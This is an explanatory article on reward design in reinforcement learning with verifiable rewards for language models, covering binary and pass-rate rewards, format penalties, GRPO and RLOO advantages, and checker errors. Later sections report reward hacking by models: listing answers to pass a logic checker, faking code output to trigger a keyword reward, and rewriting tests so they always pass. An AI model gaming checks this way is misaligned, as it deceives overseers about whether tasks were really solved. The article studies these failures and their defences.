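# Rewarding only full solutions and penalizing malformed output in reinforcement learning for language models

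## How a language model learns from a checker's verdict

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a stage of training that begins once a language model can write fluent text. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. A program marks each attempt, and an optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Each mark is a number, called the reward, set by a rule that people write. A common rule gives 1 for a full solution and 0 for everything else, and subtracts a fixed amount if the output is so badly formatted that software cannot find an answer in it. This rule takes only a few lines of code, but its effect on the model depends on the training loop around it.

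### One pass through the loop

The trainer puts a problem into a prompt, usually with instructions on how to format the answer. The model then samples several complete answers, called rollouts, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and Li, Liu and colleagues sampled 16 in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). A parser searches each rollout for the final answer. A checker compares that answer with a reference or, if the answer is a program, runs it against unit tests. The reward rule turns the verdict into a number, and a formula turns the group's rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than some baseline. The optimizer raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability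 of those in rollouts with a negative one. The updated model then generates the next rollouts.

In large systems these steps overlap. Mistral's paper *Magistral* (2025) describes generators, verifiers and trainers that run at the same time. The generators receive new weights partway through a rollout.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes repeated attempts at the same problem as measurements of how uncertain the model is about that problem. The model learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so if eight attempts all fail or all succeed, their rewards are identical and it learns nothing from them.

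The reward in this loop is usually a terminal reward, which arrives once, at the end of the attempt. The optimizer can therefore strengthen only what the model already produces now and then. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this with a toy task that rewarded a model only for reproducing a particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but models learned quickly after fine-tuning on the quotation and failed after fine-tuning away from it, which points to the starting probability as the cause.

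### The parser and the checker fail in different ways

One problem Clay and colleagues used comes from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and (0, 0) is counted in both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

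Suppose three rollouts reach a final answer. The first writes 117 inside the LaTeX box the prompt requires. The second counts (0, 0) twice and boxes 118. The third also gets 117 but states it in a sentence, with no box.

Mistral's rule for *Magistral* scores these rollouts in two steps, leaving aside smaller adjustments for length and language. The parser first tests whether the output has one pair of tags around the reasoning and a boxed answer after it. An output that fails gets 0 and goes no further. An output that passes gets 0.1, and the parser sends the contents of the last box to the checker, which uses the algebra library SymPy among other tools to match different ways of writing the same expression. A correct answer adds 0.9. The boxed 117 therefore earns 1.0, the boxed 118 earns 0.1, and the unboxed 117 earns 0. The rollout with the counting error scores higher than the one with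 correct mathematics but no box, because the unboxed answer never reaches the checker.

The boxed 118 is a wrong answer, while the unboxed 117 is a parser failure, which depends on the parser as much as on the output. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* has the same three default rewards (0, 0.1 and 1.0), but its parser reads the model's answer from answer tags and expects a box only in the reference solution. A rollout that boxes 117 and omits the tags would get the full reward from Mistral's checker and zero from PyTorch's.

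The checker can also make mistakes. PyTorch's code compares answers symbolically if the right package is installed. Otherwise, it compares them as strings after removing spaces, commas and a few LaTeX commands, so 0.5 does not match a reference answer of 1/2. A model that answers 0.5 then receives the reward for a wrong answer, even though its answer was correct and was parsed correctly.

Programs go through the same two stages. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One problem is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero. Suppose a program adds up every number at an even position without checking that it is odd. On the first example in the problem statement, [5, 8, 7, 1], it correctly returns 12. On [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] it correctly returns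 9. On [30, 13, 24, 321] it returns 54, but the correct value is 0. The program fails despite getting two of the three right, because Chen and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes the unit tests. Mistral's checker is equally strict. It draws 20 tests at random, uses the same 20 for every rollout in the group, allows each test four seconds and 300 MB of memory, and adds the 0.9 only when all of them pass.

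For code, Mistral's parser requires a fenced code block labeled with the name of the programming language. If a rollout contains the correct function outside such a block, the parser can't extract it, and the reward is 0. A program in a proper block that crashes on its first line earns 0.1 because it meets the format requirement but fails the tests. The scheme counts the crash as a wrong answer rather than malformed output.

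Distinguishing unparsed answers from wrong ones helps diagnose a training reward that stays at zero. The model may be unable to do the mathematics, or a bug in the parser may be causing it to miss correct answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to training runs on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) lists the variance of rewards within the group, the extractor, and the format reward as the first things to check when the reward is 0. PyTorch's code makes parser failures easy to spot because it records whether the parser found an answer separately from whether the answer was right.

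### Three baselines for the advantage

A reward of 1 provides no new information on a problem the model always solves, but on a problem it solves once in fifty attempts, the same reward identifies a response worth reinforcing. The advantage accounts for this difference by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward received. Three methods of estimating the baseline are most common.

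PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, trains a value function to predict the reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, the value function $V(s_t)$ takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and estimates the reward still to come. PPO's general formula adds up prediction errors over the remaining steps, with two discount factors. If both factors equal 1 and the only reward is a terminal reward $R$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

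$$A_t = R - V(s_t).$$

The advantage can thus change from token to token. Suppose the value function estimates a 25% chance of solving the AIME problem at the start and 70% once the model has written the correct factorization. If the rollout ends in a correct boxed answer, the opening tokens get an advantage of 0.75 and the tokens after the factorization get 0.30, because success was already likely by then.

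*DeepSeekMath* describes two drawbacks of using a value function to assign that finer credit. The function is typically another network about the same size as the model being trained, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, needs no second network. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took the estimator from earlier work and applied it to language models, on the argument that a reward for the complete answer makes the complete answer one single action. The baseline for rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is the mean reward of the other rollouts:

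$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Because the baseline leaves out the rollout's own reward, it is independent of that rollout, and subtracting it does not bias the update. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO on all their datasets and models. But their rewards came from networks that approximate human preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence for training with a checker.

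GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is DeepSeek's method from *DeepSeekMath*. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar{r}$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Take a group of eight rollouts in which two are correct, under a reward of 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25. For such rewards, with $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, Bay and Yearick give the standard deviation as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. A correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

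| Method | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 | 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29 |
| Group mean only, no division | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In every row, the advantages of the two correct rollouts and the six wrong ones sum to zero. Bay and Yearick prove that reward minus group mean always equals $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, so the first two rows differ by a factor of 7/8. A small change in the learning rate compensates for this factor, so it hardly matters whether the baseline includes a rollout's own reward. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

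Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. With one correct rollout out of eight, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the lone success gets +2.65. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The division also rescales any penalty a designer adds to the reward.

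### One advantage for every token

GRPO and RLOO compute one advantage for each rollout and apply it to all its tokens. A correct rollout may contain a false start that the model abandoned halfway, and in the group of eight those tokens get the same +1.73 as the factorization that solved the problem. In the rollout with 118 in the box, the correct factorization gets −0.58 along with the counting slip. The whole derivation of the unboxed 117 also gets a low score because the box is missing.

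Training works in spite of this because the update compares rollouts. Bay and Yearick show that for a 1/0 reward the GRPO update on one problem equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation and $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the wrong rollouts more probable. If the factorization appears as often among the wrong rollouts as among the correct ones, its contributions largely cancel, and what remains is whatever sets the two sides apart. With eight rollouts that cancellation is rough. Over thousands of problems it improves. But the comparison is between high-reward and low-reward rollouts, and if a missing box is what separates them, then the box is what the model learns.

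Tokens with the same advantage can have different weights in the original GRPO objective, which averages over the tokens within each rollout. A token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Mistral removes this dependence on length by dividing by the total length of the group instead. GRPO also inherits clipping from PPO, which means the objective stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction in the favored direction since the model sampled it. A setting of 0.2, or 20%, did best in the tests by Schulman and colleagues.

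### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Researchers usually judge the trained model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is fully correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

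The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. A more obvious method takes the observed success rate of 0.25 and computes $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. Its estimates are too low on average, so Chen and colleagues advise against it. They used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

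A model's pass@$k$ score can depend a good deal on $k$. Codex, Chen and colleagues' model, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A low pass@1 with a high pass@100 means the model can find solutions but does so unreliably.

For $k = 1$ the pass@k formula reduces to $c/n$, which is 0.25 in the group of eight, equal to the mean reward. Under a plain 1/0 rule, the training curve is therefore a running estimate of pass@1 on the training problems. If the rule also rewards correct formatting or penalizes its absence, the curve reflects both correctness and formatting.

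Anyone who writes a reward rule has four decisions to make. The first is what counts as a full solution and how much reward it gets. The second is whether the program that handled two of the three lists gets partial credit. The third is how large the penalty for malformed output should be, which determines how far the unboxed 117 falls below the boxed 118, if at all. The fourth is how to test, after training, whether a model solves more problems or has only learned to use the box, since the average reward goes up in both cases.

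## Setting the reward for a fully solved task

What a model learns from a binary reward depends on what the checker counts as solved. A math problem usually counts as solved if the final answer is equivalent to the reference, whatever the derivation, and a programming problem if the program passes every test within the resource limits. Both criteria only approximate correctness, because the checker can fail to match the answer from a sound derivation to the reference, and a wrong program can pass every test.

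### Choosing problems that a checker can grade

Comparing final answers works only if each problem has a single answer that software can check. For *Magistral*, Mistral removed proofs and problems with several parts, and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones. A model that guesses among four options would earn the full reward a quarter of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and its university partners on a training system derived from GRPO, used only problems with integer answers. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$.

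Mistral requires a program to pass 20 randomly selected tests and uses the same 20 for the whole group. Some bugs still get through. A program with a bug that 5% of the available tests would expose passes 20 random tests about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). If each rollout had its own selection, two identical programs in one group could get opposite rewards, and the optimizer would reinforce one and suppress the other. Sharing the tests ensures that identical programs get the same reward, though a buggy program can still earn the full reward.

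The tests may be wrong. Mistral ran known solutions against every test and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed enough but none matched the expected output, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the solutions' most common result.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often math checkers reject answers known to be correct. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a trailing period, and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them. In that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so most of the problem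 is careless string handling. The percentages are useful for comparing checkers, but they don't predict how often correct answers would be rejected in a training run, because models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" against "180 minutes".

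*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports wrong rejections as a share of all answers, whereas the 38.5% figure is a share of rejected answers only. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, or 10.4%, and wrongly accepted none. One of the rejected answers was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer of 448/15625.

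These false negatives do the most harm when the checker rejects every correct rollout in a group. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, but the share was only 35% when the language models did the grading. So for 15% of the problems, the model had found a solution but learned nothing from it.

A model can learn to avoid some rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that deliberately rejected correct answers containing a common LaTeX marker. The models stopped using the marker and then reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Strict parsing of this kind mainly slows training. But a model cannot always avoid the form the checker rejects, for example when the right answer is a phrase.

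To address this, Xu and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers the rules reject, which raised pass rates by up to 10% across several benchmarks. Replacing the rules entirely with a language model is riskier, because language-model judges tend to accept too many answers. On the same 500 MATH problems, one such judge wrongly accepted 168 answers, including one whose boxes were empty.

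### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

The HumanEval program that adds up every number at an even position, odd or not, would count as a full solution if its only tests were [5, 8, 7, 1] and [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], because neither list has an even number at an even position to expose the missing check. Established test suites have such gaps too. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered pass@k by as much as 28.9%. Math checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, but Xin found one that accepts every off-by-one answer once the reference reaches 10,000, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000.

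If such errors were random, training would often survive them. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. The expected reward is then $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With a perfect checker, $J$ is 1. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.7, so correct answers still earn more reward on average, but by a smaller margin. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered the final MATH score of Qwen2.5-7B only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Models vary in how many flipped rewards they tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

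Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn to trigger them. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies it with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or not. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives every train the right label. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on, just as a program can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs.

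Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again to catch such lists. A real rule still works because it refers to attributes such as color, while a list fails because the names in it no longer exist.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the score after renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap opened in the run with the renaming check. Because only the checker differed between the runs, this is good evidence that the loophole caused the behavior, although it comes from one small model and one kind of task.

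Helff and colleagues also tested finished models, but those results are weaker evidence. GPT-5 Nano resorted to lists on 184 of the 250 tasks in the hardest tier, and GPT-5 did so on one. Models trained without verifiable rewards never did. However, Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards never used lists either.

Thin test suites did less harm in a direct test on programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, with either about 3 or about 105 tests per task. The thin suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with it scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks than the model trained with the larger suite. About half of the programs that passed the thin suite and failed the larger one were really wrong.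 Such programs were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training did not seem to teach the model to exploit the gaps. Zhang limits the main conclusion to small models and 400 steps, though such programs did not become more common when training continued to 800 steps.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes competing accounts of whether training tolerates false positives or amplifies them. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest how both can be true. In some runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a particular keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and invented the code's output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.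 Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

A keyword works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same habit. The same is true of listing the trains. The bugs in Zhang's experiment were mostly specific to one task, which may be why training did not spread them. A low initial error rate therefore gives little assurance, and Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

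The training curve cannot reveal false positives because they look like any other success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the full training record does not help detect them, so someone has to label a sample of responses independently. Zhang did this before training with only 16 programs per task from the untrained model, flagging tasks where programs passed the thin test suite but failed the larger one. The flagged tasks were largely the ones that later gave undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many generated inputs to find its defects before the model does.

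### How GRPO divides credit between right and wrong answers

Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ rollouts in a group are correct and that the reward is 1 or 0. The mean reward is then $k/N$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - k/N}{\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same result in terms of the success rate $k/N$. For a group of 16 it gives these values:

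| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A checker's mistakes do more harm on very hard and very easy problems, because rare outcomes get the largest advantages. If all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of this size. If eight are correct and the checker also accepts one wrong rollout, the wrong one gets only +0.88.

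*DAPO* uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In GRPO, this has the same effect as using 1 and 0. If $r$ is the 1-or-0 reward, the *DAPO* reward is $2r-1$. Subtracting the group mean removes the −1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 2. Any other two values also have the same effect, as long as the correct answer gets the higher one. A reward of 0.9 for a full solution is therefore no weaker than a reward of 1, provided that no other term is added to the reward.

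The two schemes differ if the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. With RLOO, for example, moving from 1/0 to 1/−1 doubles every advantage, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Mistral does not divide by the group's standard deviation but later divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch, which cancels the factor of 2. In PPO, the learned value function takes time to adjust. If it predicts 0 at the start, a wrong answer gets an advantage of 0 under the 1/0 scheme and −1 under the 1/−1 scheme.

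The 1/0 and 1/−1 scales also differ in effect when a third outcome has its own fixed reward. *DAPO* subtracts up to 1 from answers that run too long. On its 1/−1 scale, a correct answer with the full penalty scores 0 and a wrong answer of normal length scores −1, so the correct answer still scores higher. With the same penalty on a 1/0 scale, both score 0, so training doesn't favor the correct one. To have the same effect on this scale, the penalty would have to be half as large. Default values can cause a similar problem. If the checker crashes and the software records a 0, the rollout counts as wrong on the 1/0 scale but as halfway between right and wrong on the 1/−1 scale.

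### How often a group teaches the model anything

A group is uninformative if its rollouts all succeed or all fail. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all $N$ succeed with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the group is informative is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Informative groups, N = 16 | Informative groups, N = 64 |
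|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 47% |

When a model succeeds in one of every thousand attempts, more than 98% of groups of 16 contain no success and are wasted. If the success rate is zero, no group size helps. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task, Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training, and it still scored 0% afterwards.

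A starting success rate above zero is not always enough for training to succeed. On the AIME problem whose answer is 117, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above the rate from which Qwen2-7B learned the quotation, and reached only 10.2%. Changing the reward to give partial credit for intermediate steps raised the rate to 92%. Several other remedies leave the reward unchanged.

### Finding more informative groups

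The simplest approach is to train only on problems of suitable difficulty. Mistral began with 699,000 math problems, of which 501,000 had a suitable format, and kept 38,000 after two rounds of difficulty filtering. In the first round, Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped those it never solved or solved too often. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and used it to regrade the entire original set. This second round kept hard problems that the weaker first model would have discarded as unsolvable. Mistral also removed problems on which most attempts agreed on an answer other than the reference, since the reference was probably wrong.

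Sixteen attempts at 501,000 problems come to about 8 million solutions per round, and Mistral used the 24-billion-parameter model only for grading. The filter also removes useful problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so most such problems look unsolvable. Problems also look unsolvable if the checker cannot recognize their correct answers. Removing this second group has a drawback, because Xu and colleagues found that models trained on easily verified questions did poorly on questions that are hard to verify.

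A filter applied before training also goes out of date, because as the model improves, it solves more of the remaining problems on every attempt. *DAPO* therefore filters during training: it discards uninformative groups and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single addition. The system already had *DAPO*'s other improvements, however, so the result does not show what resampling would do on its own.

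If half the groups are informative, filling a batch takes twice as many rollouts. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because the longest rollouts take up most of the generation time anyway, and its run reached the same score sooner with resampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy with groups of eight. It attributes this to resampling, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. But the method in *DAPO* discards whole groups, so the two experiments may not have tested the same thing.

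*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the stronger objection that resampling with a fixed group size keeps discarding the hardest problems, and training shifts towards those of medium difficulty. This follows from the formula, since at a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 are discarded however many times the trainer resamples.

Larger groups are more likely to be informative on hard problems, but they use rollouts inefficiently. With 64 rollouts and a 1% success rate, one group of 64 is informative 47% of the time, while four groups of 16, each on a different problem, produce 0.6 informative groups on average. At a 10% success rate, the averages are 1 informative group for the single large group and 3.3 for the four smaller ones. Large groups therefore make sense mainly for hard problems that the trainer cannot replace with others. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes adapting the number of samples to the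 prompt.

A supervised warm start raises the model's starting success rate by fine-tuning it on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. On the AIME problem, Clay and colleagues used this method to raise the starting rate from 3.9% to 26.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%. They fine-tuned the model on the answer to that same problem, so the experiment shows that a higher starting rate helps, but not that a warm start carries over to new problems. For Qwen3-8B, the same method raised the final score on the film quotation from 0% to 100%.

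The solutions for a warm start usually come from a stronger model, and the student may copy its bad habits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. They collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed only because o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

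Without a warm start, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini attempts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated in 96.3% of its final answers. The effect was weaker in some models, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. A checker that the model could not alter, and that tested the expression against the original puzzle, would have caught the bad examples before fine-tuning.

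Starting with easier problems can also raise the success rate on harder ones, if the skills carry over. Mistral's second filtering round indirectly supports this. Its grader had trained on problems that Mistral Large 2 could sometimes solve, and it could then judge harder ones that Mistral Large 2 would have discarded. But the graders were different models, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference. Easy problems also stop being useful quickly. Once the model solves a problem 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts are informative, the same as at 1%. The trainer therefore has to keep measuring success rates, which takes extra rollouts, and moving on to harder problems.

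## Deciding whether to pay for the share of tests passed

On a hard programming problem, all the rollouts in a group may fail, and a binary reward then teaches the model nothing. The failures are rarely equal, though. One program may crash on its first line while another goes wrong only when a list is empty. A pass-rate reward uses this difference by giving each program the share of unit tests it passes. For a problem with $K$ tests, let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The two rewards are then

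$$R_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}} = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The HumanEval program with the missing odd-number check passes two of its three tests, so it receives 0.67 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward.

*RefineRL* (2026), on contest programming, instead defines a linear reward that counts only the tests a program passes before its first failure, so the order of the tests affects the reward. The HumanEval program earns 0.67 if the list that exposes its bug comes last and 0 if that list comes first. The checker can stop at the first failure, as it can with a binary reward, whereas the ordinary pass rate requires it to run every test.

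### Reasons to expect an improvement

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for rewarding pass rates in *Klear-Reasoner*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Models often write code that is mostly right and fails only in corner cases. A binary reward gives such code 0, so training makes no use of what the model did well. Under their rule, a program that passes 4 of 16 tests gets 0.25, and a later attempt that passes 8 gets 0.5. They also expect steadier training, because full solutions are rare at first and a reward that is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1 makes updates noisy.

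Rewarding the pass rate also softens the effect of a faulty test. If one of 16 tests has the wrong expected output, every correct program fails it. The binary reward then scores correct programs the same as programs that crash, while the pass-rate reward gives them 0.94, probably the highest score in the group. Su and colleagues found such tests in open code datasets. To deal with them, they dropped problems on which DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did poorly.

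For these reasons, a model plausibly learns faster when it is rewarded for the share of tests passed. It is unclear whether it ends up solving more problems, because this reward also goes to programs that pass some tests without solving the problem.

### Three comparisons on contest problems

Li and colleagues, at Nanjing University, tested this in May 2026 by training the same models with each reward and changing nothing else. They trained on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, two collections of contest and interview problems, and tested the models on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per step, and so produced about 786,000 programs. The current model wrote every batch, and the trainer used each batch for only one update, so GRPO's clipping never took effect. GRPO and RLOO therefore differed only in how they computed the advantage.

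Li and colleagues trained three models with GRPO: Qwen3-4B; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model; and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the last one with RLOO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
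|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1, the two rewards scored within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four pairs, and Qwen3-4B scored 2.2 points higher with the binary reward. Small differences here mean little. In the RLOO pair, for example, the pass-rate reward scored a point higher on LiveCodeBench and a point lower on LeetCode. At pass@16, the binary reward scored higher in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

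A two-point difference on 403 problems is about eight problems. For DeepSeek's model with GRPO, Li and colleagues counted the test problems that each run solved at least once in 16 attempts. Of the 23 problems that only one run solved, the binary run solved 15 and the pass-rate run solved 8. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The binary run did better in all four pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the pairs share the same test problems, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. The results are good evidence that rewarding pass rates brings no large gain, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

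On DeepSeek's model with GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary reward then caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For example, suppose half the programs in a group of 16 pass 10% of the tests and the other half pass 15%. The standard deviation is 0.025, so GRPO gives the two halves advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had solved the problem and half had failed completely. RLOO gives them −0.027 and +0.027. GRPO therefore makes large updates based on small differences in pass rate while full solutions are scarce, which speeds up early training whether or not those differences are meaningful.

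With DeepSeek's model and GRPO, the run rewarded by pass rate and the run with the binary reward agreed on 97% of the 3,521 training problems. Both solved 2,650, and neither solved 774. Of the rest, 52 were solved by one run only and 45 by the other. People introduce partial credit for problems like the 774, where the binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. If it helped there, the pass-rate run should have solved many problems that the binary run never solved, but it solved at most 52.

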